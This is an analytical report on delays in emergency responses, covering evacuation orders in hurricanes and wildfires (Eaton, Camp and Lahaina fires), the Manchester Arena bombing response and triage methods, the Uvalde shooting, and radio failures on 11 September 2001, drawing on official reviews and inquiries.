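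Late evacuation orders have continued since Katrina. During Hurricane Ian in 2022, uncertainty about the storm's path led Lee County, Florida, to order evacuations a day later than its own strategy seemed to require, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in Planetizen's *Hurricane Ian*. An early count put the county's deaths at 55.

Officials were better prepared for Hurricane Milton in October 2024. Hillsborough and Pinellas counties, around Tampa Bay in Florida, ordered people out of their lowest areas on Monday 7 October, about two days before the storm came ashore. Both counties already had maps of lettered evacuation zones, so officials did not have to work out that weekend who should leave. The state offered free Uber rides to shelters. Residents also had reason to take the order seriously, because Hurricane Helene had drowned people in Pinellas two weeks earlier.

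Milton came ashore south of Tampa Bay, which escaped the surge that officials had feared, so it's hard to say how many lives the early orders saved. Tornadoes killed six people in St. Lucie County, on the opposite coast, hours before landfall. Planning based on coastal surge zones also leaves out inland communities. Helene had earlier killed about 250 people, many of them in North Carolina, where floods and landslides struck mountain communities. Lehman and colleagues found that inland counties issue evacuation warnings significantly later than coastal ones.

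## Wildfire evacuation orders, from Paradise to Altadena

A hurricane forecast covers a whole coast and gives officials days to respond. In a wildfire they have hours at most, and they must choose which neighbourhoods to evacuate while still finding out where the fire is.

The Eaton Fire started shortly after 6 pm on 7 January 2025 in the hills above Altadena, a town north of Los Angeles. County investigators attributed it to electrical arcing on an out-of-service transmission tower, according to FOX 11's *Cause of deadly Eaton Fire revealed in official LA County Fire report* (2026). The fire destroyed more than 9,400 buildings and killed 19 people, all but one of them west of Lake Avenue, the town's main north-south street. The first evacuation order for that side of town came about nine hours after the fire started.

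### How officials decide whom to evacuate

In Los Angeles County, an evacuation order passes through five stages:

1. Field observation: fire crews, sheriff's deputies, pilots and 911 callers report where they see flames.
2. Unified command: senior fire and sheriff's officers at a command post put the reports together and judge who is in danger.
3. Choice of zones: they pick from a map of numbered zones drawn up in advance.
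4. Request: they tell the county's Office of Emergency Management which zones to alert, and whether to send a warning (get ready to leave) or an order (leave now).
5. Message: the office's staff send the alert to mobile phones in those zones.

Picking zones is quicker than describing boundaries street by street, and it lets officials clear the most threatened streets before other traffic fills the roads. But people in a zone left off the list get no message and may take the silence to mean they are safe. Residents also need to know which zone they live in. *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025), which the consulting firm McChrystal Group prepared for the county, found significant gaps in the public's understanding of the zones. The firm also found that each public notification took 20 to 30 minutes to go out, according to FOX 11's *LA County response to deadly fires slowed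 by lack of resources*.

### Why the fire front is a poor guide

Officials often track a wildfire by its front, the continuous line of flames at its leading edge. In a strong wind, houses can catch fire far ahead of the front because the wind carries burning bark, twigs and bits of buildings onto roofs, into gutters and through attic vents. Firefighters call a new fire that starts this way a spot fire. A burning house also gives off embers and can ignite the house next door.

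If the front is d kilometres away and moves at v kilometres per hour, it arrives after d / v hours. If the wind carries embers s kilometres ahead of the front, houses may start to burn after only

(d − s) / v

hours. In the fire that destroyed Paradise, California, in 2018, researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) traced spot fires up to 6.3 km ahead. With embers landing that far ahead of a front 10 km away that advances at 5 km per hour, the first houses could be burning after 44 minutes instead of two hours. Most embers land much closer and go out, so the formula gives the earliest time to worry about, and a rather pessimistic one.

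Spot fires are also harder to interpret from a command post than a fire front, which appears on a map as a line with a direction. Commanders learn of spot fires through scattered reports of burning houses and trees, any one of which might be an ordinary fire.

### The night of the Eaton Fire

Los Angeles County's published extracts from the McChrystal review describe winds of 90 miles per hour near the fire and 65 in Altadena. Aircraft flew for only 30 minutes before the wind grounded them at 6:45 pm, so commanders could no longer see the fire from above. The first evacuation orders went out at 7:26 pm, and by 10:30 pm commanders had extended orders or warnings to 27 more zones. An Associated Press analysis in The Independent's *California announces investigation into delayed evacuation orders during LA-area wildfire* (2026) found that no neighbourhood west of Lake Avenue had received even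 a warning by midnight.

Most of the times in the table come from the county's extracts. Others come from two reports that California's governor commissioned from the Fire Safety Research Institute. The Los Angeles Times described the first. Los Angeles Times' *Botched Altadena evacuations, dysfunction in Pacific Palisades* (2026) and Infobae's *Una investigación reveló las fallas de coordinación que agravaron los incendios* (2026) describe the second, from October 2026. The time the front crossed Lake Avenue comes from Los Angeles County Fire Department's *County of Los Angeles Fire Department Releases Independent Investigation Findings* (2026), which summarises a review by the consultants Citygate Associates.

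| Time | Event | Minutes from the first alert west of Lake Avenue |
|---|---|---|
| 9:30 pm | Spot fires are burning west of where the fire began | 355 before |
| 10:50 pm | 911 callers report fire west of Lake Avenue | 275 before |
| Before 12:25 am | Deputies go door to door in west Altadena; at around the same time, paramedics there report embers falling "like snow" and several buildings on fire | More than 180 before |
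| 12:55 am | First confirmed burning building west of Lake Avenue | 150 before |
| 2:18 am | Field staff report over the radio that the front seems to be moving west | 67 before |
| About 3:00 am | Commanders ask for an alert | 25 before |
| 3:25 am | First alert west of Lake Avenue | 0 |
| 5:13 am | The main front crosses Lake Avenue | 108 after |
| 5:50 am | Last part of west Altadena gets its alert | 145 after |

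The first alert came 150 minutes after the first confirmed burning building. For the first 83 minutes (55 per cent), commanders had not heard the report that made them act. They then took 42 minutes (28 per cent) to choose zones and ask for an alert, and the alerting office took 25 minutes (17 per cent) to send it. As at Oroville, more than half the time passed before the people who could order an evacuation had the information they needed.

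Measuring the delay from 12:55 is cautious. None of the places the earlier 911 callers named appears on the state's list of damaged buildings, so the callers may have seen burning trees or misjudged where the flames were. But if they were right about fire west of Lake Avenue, the delay was over four and a half hours.

Other people had better information than the commanders. The paramedics who reported the embers did not belong to the organisation formally fighting the fire, and the commanders never received their report. More than three hours before the first alert, deputies were telling people in west Altadena to leave, but the fire department had not made evacuation a formal part of the command structure, though some crews assumed it had. At 2:19 am most of the firefighting resources were still east of Lake Avenue, and county officials did not understand until dawn that the fire had crossed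 it.

If commanders had received the paramedics' report by 12:25 and then taken as long to decide and send the alert as they actually did, it would have gone out by about 1:30, nearly two hours sooner. Sending the alert instantly at 3:00 would have saved 25 minutes, and also making the decision instantly at 2:18 would have saved 67 minutes in total. The saving of nearly two hours isn't certain, because a commander who heard about a few burning buildings might have wanted more proof before waking thousands of people.

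Most of the 42 minutes was probably spent finding out where the fire was. According to the Los Angeles Times' *More failures found in L.A.’s response to 2025 fires, per state auditors* (2026), California's state auditor found that in one case the fire department took more than 40 minutes to confirm the fire's location, and that the alert went out more than an hour after the department learned of a possible threat. Those figures closely match the interval from 2:18 to 3:25.

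Lack of authority was a smaller problem. The Office of Emergency Management had the means to send alerts, but its staff did so only on request. Between 1:12 and 3:00 am they received no request for this fire, because the fire department believed that every threatened area had already been alerted. The commanders did have the power to order an evacuation, and they used it once they believed the fire was moving west.

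Responders were also short of equipment. The wind had grounded the aircraft, and better communication could not have changed that. The sheriff's department had too few vehicles to cover every neighbourhood. But the paramedics' report was available that night, and passing it on would have required no extra equipment.

### Was the order late?

The reviewers disagree about whether anyone was at fault. In a September 2025 review commissioned by the county's Board of Supervisors, McChrystal's consultants reported a series of weaknesses but no "single point of failure". County policies contradicted each other on who could decide to issue warnings and orders, and departments used separate tools that gave them different pictures of the fire. The alerting office had 37 full-time staff for the whole county, and the sheriff's department had more than 900 vacancies. LAist's *LA County report on Eaton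 and Palisades fires finds failings* (2025) quotes them calling the county's alert practices "outdated, unclear and contradictory".

All this explains how alerts in general could be slow, but little about why west Altadena waited longer than the east. Colorado Boulevard's *LA County Releases Troubling Report on Delayed Evacuation Alerts During Eaton Fire* reports that Judy Chu, who represents the area in Congress, complained that the review still did not explain a delay of hours. Los Angeles County answers in its *Eaton & Palisades Fires After-Action Reviews and Reports* that an after-action report is not meant to investigate or assign blame.

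The fire department then commissioned Citygate to examine the decisions made between 9 pm and 6 am. In May 2026 Citygate concluded that commanders had not delayed the orders. According to its review, they could not follow the fire's spread without aircraft, so they used methods that had worked before. When the report came in at 2:18 am, they immediately began work on new orders. Citygate also stressed that the first order west of Lake Avenue went out before the fire front crossed the avenue.

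Part of the dispute is about a phone call shortly before midnight. Fire department staff in Altadena told McChrystal's reviewers that they had suggested evacuating the foothills all the way west to La Cañada because of the wind. Staff at the command post did not remember this. If the call went as the field staff recalled, commanders had a proposal to evacuate the area about four hours before the first alert.

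Citygate found text messages sent shortly after the call, which took place at 11:23 pm. In texts at 11:30 and 11:32, the field staff named two zones to evacuate "all along the foothill". Both zones are in Sierra Madre, a small city to the east, and Citygate concluded that the conversation had been about Sierra Madre. McChrystal's reviewers added the texts to their account in an amendment, McChrystal Group's *After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* (2026), but were more cautious about what they showed. They wrote that the texts do not confirm that anyone discussed evacuating the foothills from Altadena to La Cañada, and they left all their findings unchanged.

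The texts weaken the field staff's account, but they don't prove what the staff said on the phone seven minutes earlier. According to Citygate, the two Sierra Madre zones had been under evacuation orders since 11:08 pm, so the first text seems to be a request for something that had been done 22 minutes earlier. Even on Citygate's reading, staff in the field may not have known which orders were in force.

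The larger disagreement is about what counts as the fire's arrival. The first order came 108 minutes before the fire front but 150 minutes after the first confirmed burning building. The burning building is the better measure for deciding when people should leave, because a house set alight by an ember is as dangerous to the people inside as one the front has reached.

Even measured against the fire front, Citygate's point holds only for the first alert. Joy Chen, who runs a network of fire survivors, said her alert came at 5:45 am, according to HeySoCal's *Investigation finds no fault in Eaton Fire evacuation decisions*. She called it very misleading to say that orders for west of Lake had gone out at 3:25. Her account fits the research institute's finding that the last part of west Altadena got its alert at 5:50, 37 minutes after the front crossed Lake Avenue. Another group, Altadena for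 Accountability, objected that Citygate had relied on the memories and records of fire department insiders and pushed residents' experiences aside.

The later state reviews support the residents on timing. The institute's October 2026 report found that more than an hour passed between the radio report and the order for most of west Altadena. Two months later the state auditor found that nine zones there got no evacuation order by phone until the fire was within half a mile or already inside them. One zone in the middle of Altadena never got one, which the county blamed on a system problem. Los Angeles County disagreed with several of the auditor's findings, and the fire department called parts of the audit inaccurate, according to Canyon News' *State Audit Says Palisades Fire Alerts Came Too Late* (2026).

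State guidelines also recommend broadcast alerts that interrupt television and radio, though power cuts that night would have silenced many televisions. County officials told the auditor they had not considered these alerts because the alerts can't be limited to one area and might have caused confusion or panic. The concern was reasonable, since two days later a software fault sent a phone warning meant for one area to the entire county.

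Some blame the hazard itself, arguing that no agency had planned for such a fire. Becker (2026) reports in *No single failure explains the devastation of the LA fires, report finds* that the institute concluded the fires overwhelmed a system never designed for a wind-driven blaze moving through a city. Derek Alkonis, one of the institute's researchers, said it "outmatched what available suppression could do", according to CBS News' *New study on Palisades and Eaton fires identifies lessons for future*. The fire's severity convincingly explains the loss of 9,400 buildings, but it explains the deaths in west Altadena less convincingly, because residents could have left without anyone putting the fire out. Alkonis also said that commanders had not given evacuation a high priority.

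Nobody has shown how many of the 18 people who died west of Lake Avenue would have survived with an earlier alert. The circumstances of several deaths suggested to the institute's researchers that some residents did not know how close the fire was. The average age of the dead was 77, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Announces Investigation into Eaton Fire Emergency Response*. Many older people need a relative or carer to fetch them, and an alert at 1:30 would have given that person almost two more hours.

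### The civil rights investigation

West Altadena is a historically Black community, and the wealthier eastern side of town got its warnings hours earlier. In February 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opened an investigation into whether the emergency response involved race, age or disability discrimination. CBS News' *California AG Bonta launches civil rights probe of Eaton Fire response* quotes him as saying that there was "indisputably" a delay and that his office wanted to know why.

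The county replied that its responders had done their best in extreme conditions and that no review had found bias, according to Los Angeles Times' *California launches civil rights probe into botched evacuations in historically Black Altadena* (2026). Citygate later said it had found no evidence of bias in the commanders' decisions. But Bonta is also asking whether the county's systems harmed some groups more than others, even unintentionally. For example, alerts that require people to sign up will miss more of those who rarely use smartphones. Some difference in timing was likely because the fire started to the east, and the timeline alone can't show whether discrimination widened the gap. Bonta's department said it could give no updates while it investigates, and the county lists the investigation as opened, with no result.

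### Paradise: too many cars for the roads

People in Paradise had much less time. The Camp Fire started at about 6:30 am on 8 November 2018 near a power line in the hills of northern California. By about 8:00 it had reached the edge of the town, about 11 km from where it started, and embers were lighting fires further in. The fire killed 85 people and destroyed more than 18,000 buildings. The sheriff of Butte County, which includes Paradise, was still Kory Honea, who had ordered the evacuation below Oroville Dam the year before.

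Paradise had prepared better than most towns. It had evacuation zones and had practised turning its main road one-way. It planned to empty the zones in turn so that the roads would not jam. At about 8:00, officials ordered the eastern zones to leave, and they extended the order to the rest of town as the fire spread. But the plan depended on the fire also reaching the zones in turn, and NIST's reconstruction shows that embers had set fires in several parts of town before the fire front came through.

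A rough calculation shows that even an earlier order could not have emptied Paradise before the fire arrived. The town had about 26,000 residents, who would have needed 13,000 cars at two people per car. Four roads led south out of town, with about five outbound lanes in total. If each lane carried 1,000 cars an hour in thick smoke, the evacuation would have taken 2.6 hours. The fire reached the town an hour and a half after it started, and no one could have known at the start that it would get there.

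The main limit in Paradise was that the fire spread faster than the roads could carry people out. Traffic stopped, fire blocked some routes, and more than a thousand people sheltered in car parks and on other open ground. Alerts were also a problem, because the county relied on a phone system that residents had to sign up for and did not send the kind of alert that reaches every mobile phone in an area. Most of the dead were over 65, and searchers found most of them in or near their homes rather than in cars. For them, a timely warning and someone to drive them may have mattered more than the traffic.

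### Lahaina: a fire that came back

The fire that destroyed Lahaina, on the island of Maui, on 8 August 2023 killed 102 people. Hawaii's attorney general commissioned the Fire Safety Research Institute to study it. A fire had broken out above the town at about 6:35 that morning. Crews left at about 2:17 pm, believing they had put it out. By about 2:52 it had flared up again, and strong winds drove it downhill through the town to the sea that afternoon.

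A phone alert went out at about 4:15, roughly 80 minutes after the fire returned. That was faster than in west Altadena, but Lahaina had far less time to spare. Power and mobile service were failing, so many people never received the alert. Fallen poles and road closures pushed drivers onto the seafront street, where traffic stopped. Some people survived only by getting into the ocean. The island's emergency agency did not sound its outdoor sirens. The agency's head, Herman Andaya, said afterwards that people might have mistaken the sirens for a tsunami warning and run uphill into the fire.

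Once the fire had returned, speed and blocked roads were the main limits, and the failing phone network would have made even an immediate alert less effective. Officials could have decided on the sirens sooner, or agreed beforehand what the sirens should mean in a fire. But the most time was available earlier in the day, in the hours when crews were still at the burned ground and the 35 minutes or so afterward when nobody was watching it.

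Officials had a similar chance to act earlier in Pacific Palisades, on the coast west of Los Angeles, where a fire broke out on the same day as the Eaton Fire. The alert for nearby Mandeville Canyon came about 27 minutes after the fire arrived, and for some Palisades residents the only road out was already burning. The city's emergency department pointed out that one alert could not have come before the fire, because it covered the zone where the fire began. But the fire had grown out of a smaller one that firefighters contained on 1 January, which left them six days to put it out. The institute found that the Los Angeles Fire Department had failed to act on several warnings that the smaller fire was still smouldering, and found no evidence that anyone had monitored the burned area as the dangerous winds approached.

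## Mass-casualty incidents: where the injured wait

After a bombing or a mass shooting, it is usually too late to warn people, and survival can depend on how long each injured person waits for treatment. Planners call an event a mass-casualty incident when it injures more people than the available responders and hospitals can treat at once. Responders must then decide which of the injured have to wait.

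### Sorting the injured

Triage is the sorting of casualties by urgency. One widely used method is START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment), which a hospital and a fire department in Newport Beach, California, developed in the early 1980s. The assessor works through these tests in order and stops at the first one that settles the category:

1. Walking: anyone who can walk is "minor" (green) and moves to a separate area.
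2. Breathing: if a person isn't breathing, the assessor opens the airway. Someone who then starts to breathe is "immediate" (red), and someone who doesn't counts as dead or beyond help (black).
3. Breathing rate: anyone taking more than 30 breaths a minute is immediate.
4. Circulation: the assessor presses a fingernail until it turns white. If the colour takes more than two seconds to return, the person is immediate. Some versions check for a pulse at the wrist instead.
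5. Awareness: anyone who can't follow a simple command, such as "squeeze my hand", is immediate. Everyone else is "delayed" (yellow).

The assessor stops to treat people only by opening an airway or controlling severe bleeding.

The cut-offs are compromises. Lowering the limit for breathing rate catches more people in danger but also lengthens the queue of urgent cases. Vassallo, Smith and Wallis (2017) proposed a limit of 24 breaths a minute for a method they tested on trauma records, in *Major incident triage and the implementation of a new triage tool*. Vital signs can also mislead early on, because someone bleeding inside the chest may still seem fairly well.

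Suppose two assessors have 60 casualties to sort and spend 30 to 60 seconds on each. Each assessor sees 30 people, so sorting takes 15 to 30 minutes. The table compares this with later waits. It assumes that 20 of the 60 are urgent and can't walk, and its other figures are also invented for illustration.

| Stage | Assumption | How long the last person waits |
|---|---|---|
| Triage of all 60 | Two assessors, 30 to 60 seconds each | 15 to 30 minutes |
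| Carrying out the 20 urgent casualties | Five stretchers, 10-minute round trip | Up to 40 minutes |
| Leaving for hospital | Seven ambulances, one patient each, 45-minute round trip | 90 minutes |
| Surgery, if one hospital takes 10 of them | Three operating theatres, two hours per operation | 6 hours |

None of this can start until responders reach the casualties. If commanders hold crews back for 40 minutes, that wait is longer than the triage. Faster triage would save minutes, while adding ambulances or spreading patients across more hospitals could save hours. But triage also determines who goes in the first seven ambulances, and that choice may matter more than how long triage takes.

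### Manchester Arena, 22 May 2017

At 10:31 pm on 22 May 2017, a suicide bomber killed 22 people in the City Room, a foyer of the Manchester Arena, as families were leaving an Ariana Grande concert. Another 237 people were physically injured, 91 of them seriously or very seriously. The times below come from the Manchester Arena Inquiry (2022). Greater Manchester Police and British Transport Police both responded because the arena adjoins a railway station.

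| Minutes after the explosion | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 | Greater Manchester Police tell the fire control room |
| 8 | British Transport Police declare a major incident |
| 9 | A fire officer sends crews to gather at Philips Park Fire Station |
| 12 | Firearms officers make a first quick check of the City Room |
| 14 | The ambulance service declares a major incident |
| 22 | The first paramedic enters the City Room |
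| 36 | The first casualty reaches the treatment area in the station |
| 44 | Two more paramedics enter the City Room |
| 68 | The last living casualty leaves the City Room |
| 125 | The first fire engine reaches the station |
| 146 | Greater Manchester Police declare a major incident |
| 259 | The last casualties leave for hospital |

Firearms officers quickly established that there was no armed attacker in the room, and unarmed police went in to help. But only one paramedic worked there during the first 44 minutes, and he arrived halfway through. Paramedics took no stretchers into the room, and police, arena staff and members of the public carried the injured along a raised walkway and down flights of stairs on advertising boards, crowd barriers and tables.

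Suitable stretchers were close by. The first fire crew came from Manchester Central Fire Station, where ambulances later gathered, two minutes' drive from the arena. The crew drove to Philips Park, which is further away, and arrived there 45 minutes before the last living casualty left the City Room. This part of the delay was a failure of coordination, because people and equipment that the injured needed were nearby but unused. Dave Russel, the chief fire officer when the inquiry reported, called his service's response "wholly inadequate and totally ineffective" in his *Statement from Chief Fire Officer Dave Russel on the Manchester Arena Inquiry*.

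The last casualties left the treatment area 191 minutes after the City Room was clear, partly because there were too few ambulances. Only seven of the ambulance service's 319 vehicles could set off immediately, because the rest were dealing with other emergencies. Procedure made the shortage worse, because the first crews had to treat people in the station, leaving their ambulances empty until more crews came. Paramedics also triaged the injured a second time at the station. One young woman waited two hours on the station floor in a less urgent category. When her condition changed and staff moved her to the most urgent category, she got an ambulance straight away.

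The inquiry found that the ambulance service's draft plan for spreading patients across hospitals worked well, and hospital places were not the main problem. Saunders wondered whether Britain put too much effort into preparing hospitals and too little into getting patients to them.

### The rules for working together

British emergency services already had rules for this situation, the Joint Emergency Services Interoperability Principles (JESIP). Interoperability means that separate services can communicate and work together, through both equipment and procedure. Under the principles, commanders should meet in one place, communicate clearly, coordinate their work, assess risk jointly and share what they know. The first responders on the scene should also send a standard report covering the location, hazards, access routes and casualties.

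On the night of the Manchester Arena bombing, the emergency services did not agree on a place to meet. British Transport Police chose a car park, the ambulance service sent crews to Manchester Central Fire Station, and the fire service gathered at Philips Park. At 10:50 pm, the paramedic at the arena asked for all ambulances to come to its Hunts Bank entrance. In the same minute, a more senior colleague told the control room to keep using the fire station. Six ambulances did not leave the fire station until 11:06.

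The most serious omission involved Operation Plato, the police code name for the response to a terrorist attack by roaming gunmen. Greater Manchester Police's duty officer declared it at 10:47 pm but did not tell the other services. A fire officer at police headquarters heard of it 88 minutes later, and the ambulance service's tactical commander heard three minutes after that. The duty officer had taken on four command roles within six minutes of learning about the attack, so he was badly placed to make the calls as well. Nobody noticed the omission in time, and almost all the senior commanders told the inquiry that it was not their job to check their subordinates' actions.

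A computer could have passed on the declaration the moment he made it, which would have removed one delay but might not have sent more people into the City Room. Operation Plato divides a scene into hot, warm and cold zones according to danger, and under the 2017 rules even specialist ambulance crews could not enter a hot zone. A commander who heard only the code name might have kept crews further back. Commanders needed to know what police in the City Room could see. The police commander there, the paramedic and the firearms officers all thought it was safe enough for rescuers without special protection, but nobody running the other services asked for the police commander's opinion.

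Saunders found that the services had plans, but not everyone knew them, and people who knew them didn't always understand or follow them. Earlier exercises had gone wrong in similar ways without leading to the necessary changes. At one point in the hearings he suggested abandoning JESIP, but every witness he heard thought its principles were still the best way to get the injured treated quickly, so he recommended more and better practice instead.

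Willing people may also fail to act together because they understand a shared goal differently. *Offence or Defence?* (2017), by the psychologists Nicola Power and Laurence Alison, describes this difference among emergency commanders in a simulated terrorist attack. All the services wanted to save lives, but some commanders concentrated on reaching people who needed help and others on preventing further harm. A police commander might try to save lives by looking for a second attacker, an ambulance commander by setting up a treatment area, and a fire commander by keeping crews away from a possible second bomb. They could all agree on the aim and still leave the injured waiting. Power and Alison studied an exercise, so applying their account to Manchester is an interpretation, though it fits what happened there.

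### Caution

Better communication might not have solved everything, because commanders could disagree about risk even when they talked to each other. Shortly before 1 am, senior police, ambulance and fire officers discussed the danger, and the police commander called the scene "warm going cold". Saunders listened to the recording and concluded that, nearly two and a half hours after the explosion, the officers still had no shared understanding of the risk.

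Some had accused the fire and ambulance services of being unwilling to take risks. Saunders rejected this accusation against the crews, and heard from firefighters who were angry and ashamed that they had not joined the rescue. He found some commanders too cautious about sending people into danger, though he did not think they feared for their own safety. A commander will probably have to answer for a firefighter who dies in a second explosion, but it is much harder to trace a casualty's death to a crew that stayed away.

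The National Ambulance Resilience Unit, which helps English ambulance services prepare for such attacks, proposed that crews go forward by default unless commanders have a proper reason to keep them back, and a hypothetical second bomb would not be enough. Saunders wanted the services to write this into their joint rules. He also wanted commanders to follow the judgement of whoever is most directly concerned with a decision, such as the police on where armed attackers might be, unless they have a good reason not to. That could save time because commanders would no longer have to reach full agreement at the scene.

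### Two deaths

Saunders concluded that 20 of the 22 people who died could not have survived, however good the response. John Atkinson probably would have survived with a better one. He was bleeding from leg wounds, and within five or six minutes a member of the public, Ronald Blake, had tied a belt round one leg as a tourniquet. A medical expert said Blake "did brilliantly", but the bleeding continued. Atkinson was still in the station when his heart stopped at 11:47 pm, 76 minutes after the explosion.

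It took 95 minutes to get Atkinson to hospital:

- 46 minutes in the City Room
- 7 minutes being carried to the treatment area
- 26 minutes there
- 10 minutes in the ambulance before it left
- 6 minutes on the road

Experts thought he had a high chance of surviving if he had reached hospital before his heart stopped. Saunders found that he would probably have lived if someone had largely stopped the bleeding within 45 minutes, using proper tourniquets on both legs and dressings that help blood clot. Prompt evacuation could also have saved him, and Saunders blamed the ambulance service for sending in too few paramedics. But Saunders also found that the arena's medical contractor should have had staff trained and equipped to stop the bleeding. The contractor's staff were already in the building and needed no other service's permission.

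The second case was that of Saffie-Rose Roussos, who was eight. Rescuers carried her out of the City Room 26 minutes after the explosion, and her ambulance left 20 minutes later. One group of experts thought no treatment could have saved her, while others thought survival was not impossible with the best care. Saunders accepted the first group's view of how severe her injuries were, but found a remote possibility that she could have survived.

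### When the nearest person acts

Atkinson's case also suggests that early action by the nearest person can matter more than command. Severe bleeding can kill within minutes, and one of the inquiry's experts said the best chance of stopping it comes in the first ten. The first paramedic reached the City Room 22 minutes after the explosion. Even if commanders had coordinated perfectly, someone other than a paramedic would have had to act in those first minutes. The police officers in the room wanted to help but lacked the training. Saunders recommended teaching police, firefighters, security staff and schoolchildren to stop bleeding and open airways, and putting trauma kits in public places.

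France goes further by placing doctors in some of its armed police teams. During the attack on the Bataclan theatre in Paris in 2015, two doctors went in with the police. They applied tourniquets to 15 people and packed or compressed the wounds of another 15 while officers were still looking for the attackers. All the injured had left before the police ended the threat. A doctor inside the police team doesn't have to wait for another service to declare the building safe. Saunders thought this might be hard to adopt in Britain, because ordinary armed patrols usually arrive first and there are too few such doctors to go with all of them. He still wanted police to study it further.

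Philadelphia's police have driven people with gunshot and stab wounds to hospital for decades. *Association of Police Transport With Survival Among Patients With Penetrating Trauma* (Winter, Hynes and colleagues, 2021) compared police and ambulance transport for 3,313 patients in the city. Among patients with similar injuries, about the same proportion of each group had died within 24 hours. The most severely injured were more likely to reach hospital alive if the police took them, though that does not mean more of them survived. Police cars carry far less medical equipment than ambulances, so the similar death rates suggest that a quicker journey may roughly make up for the lack of treatment on the way. However, the study did not assign patients to police cars or ambulances at random.

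Swedish data can't settle the question because police there carry so few of these patients. In *Prehospital transportation of severe penetrating trauma victims in Sweden*, five of the ten people police drove to hospital died. The death rate was not significantly different from that of ambulance patients, but the uncertainty ranged from about a third lower odds of death to eight times higher. The police patients were also less conscious on average and more often had gunshot wounds.

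Neither study tests what would happen with dozens of casualties at once. Police can easily drive one wounded man to a nearby hospital, but a line of police cars could fill that hospital with patients it can't treat. Manchester's shortage of vehicles and drivers still makes police transport attractive. Saunders asked whether police could at least drive the ambulances so that paramedics could stay with patients. Witnesses said this was not possible, but he thought there must be a workable answer.

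### Ten-second triage

Faster triage can also mean that casualties get their first treatment sooner. An English working group developed the Ten Second Triage method so that police and firefighters, not only paramedics, could sort casualties. It omits measurements such as breathing rate, prompts the user to stop severe bleeding and open airways, and gives priority to people with penetrating wounds to the torso. Only a health professional may declare someone dead. Saunders thought that triage in the City Room would have been much more efficient if all the responders had known the method.

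*The Ten Second Triage Tool* (Park, Vassallo and colleagues, 2026) compares the tool with the health service's standard method, which, unlike the tool, uses vital signs. The test involved 37 simulated casualties, 11 of whom needed urgent treatment such as a tourniquet.

| | Standard method | Ten Second Triage |
|---|---|---|
| Time to sort all 37 | 25 minutes | 5 to 8 minutes |
| Time until the last urgent casualty got treatment | 23 minutes | 3 to 7 minutes |
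| Casualties in the right category | 79% | 80% |

The times for the standard method come from a single run. Its accuracy figure also includes two later runs in which paramedics used the standard method after the quick one.

The name is a little misleading, because Park and colleagues reached about ten seconds per casualty by dividing the total time by the 37 casualties, even though ten or twenty people were working at once. In the five runs with ten responders, each casualty took about 104 seconds of one person's time, including treatment and walking between casualties. At that rate, two assessors would need 52 minutes for the 60 casualties in the earlier example. The paper also gives an average of 491 seconds until the last urgent treatment, which can't be right, because the slowest run in its results took 416 seconds.

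The test put the standard method at some disadvantage. Paramedics had 15 minutes of training in it, compared with 30 for the new method, and used it on its own only in the first run, before anyone had practised on these casualties. Several of the researchers had also helped develop the new method. Still, a gap of 16 minutes or more in treating the last urgent casualty is too large to dismiss easily. The test doesn't show whether more real patients survive, or how well the new method works when responders arrive a few at a time. In Manchester, even a perfect method would have left most of the wait for an ambulance unchanged.

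### Uvalde: 77 minutes with the police inside

On 24 May 2022, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas. According to American School & University's *Uvalde Review* (2024), police confronted and killed him 77 minutes after the first officers arrived. Some 376 officers eventually came, according to a Texas legislative committee. Police had enough officers and weapons, and the first officers had arrived within minutes.

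The US Justice Department's review found much confusion about who was in charge. It concluded that Pete Arredondo, the school district's police chief, was in effect the incident commander but set up no command structure and did not direct officers into the classrooms (Michigan Public, 2024). It also found leadership lacking in the city police, the sheriff's office and the state police. An Associated Press report published by PBS (2024) said officials showed "no urgency" about setting up a command post.

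This was partly another coordination failure, because someone with clear authority could have ended the wait by ordering officers in. But since the Columbine school shooting of 1999, American police training has told the first officers to go after an active gunman without waiting for a commander or a specialist team. Merrick Garland, then the attorney general, said that people would have survived if officers had done so, according to Education Week's *‘Cascade of Failures’ in Response to Uvalde School Shooting, Investigation Finds* (2024).

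The police instead treated the gunman as a barricaded suspect, which normally calls for patience and negotiation. That mistake made waiting for a commander seem reasonable. The rule they should have followed was meant to let officers act in the first minutes without coordinating, but it worked only if they recognised that it applied.

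## Emergency radio, from the World Trade Center to FirstNet

At the Manchester Arena in 2017, police, fire and ambulance crews all had radios on one national network and still failed to share what they knew. In New York on 11 September 2001, the police and fire departments used separate radio systems, and the fire department lost 343 people. Many Americans concluded that better radios would have saved those 343, and the United States later created a national network for emergency services. Whether such a network can speed up a response depends partly on how much radio problems contributed to the failures in New York.

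### Why services can't always talk to each other

The examples in the table come from *Heroism and Horror*, the chapter on the emergency response in the 9/11 Commission's report. The Port Authority, which built the World Trade Center, had its own police force.

| Cause | Example from New York | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Separate frequencies | Many Port Authority police from tunnels and airports could not hear the trade center's police channel | A common channel in every radio |
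| Incompatible systems | The fire department's backup communications van could not receive the police helicopters' channel | A common standard, or equipment that links two systems |
| Overloaded channels | Too many fire crews spoke at once on the North Tower's main channel | More channels, and rules on who speaks |
| Dead zones | Steel and concrete floors blocked weak portable radios | A repeater, which picks up a signal and retransmits it more strongly |
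| No rule on sharing | Fire chiefs elsewhere did not know which channel the South Tower's commander was using | Channels agreed beforehand |

Even when one radio can reach another, people still have to agree which channel to use, who should be on it and what they should report.

Only one person at a time can speak on an ordinary radio channel, so connecting more people can make an overloaded channel worse. If 32 fire companies each talk for four seconds every two minutes, they need 64 seconds of airtime a minute. On 11 September the rush of calls may have cut off a third to a half of radio transmissions, according to preliminary NIST findings in Firehouse's *Sept. 11 Probers Look at Emergency Radios* (2003). Putting the police on the same channel would have made this worse, and most crews, unlike their commanders, don't need a link between services.

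### 11 September 2001

Hijacked aircraft hit the North Tower at 8:46 am and the South Tower at 9:03. The South Tower fell at 9:59 and the North Tower at 10:28.

The fire department's radios had already failed at the World Trade Center after the 1993 bombing, and the Port Authority installed a repeater there the following year. The Port Authority recommended leaving the repeater on all the time, but the fire department wanted it on only when needed because it could interfere with other operations nearby. The department later had the controls moved to the tower lobbies.

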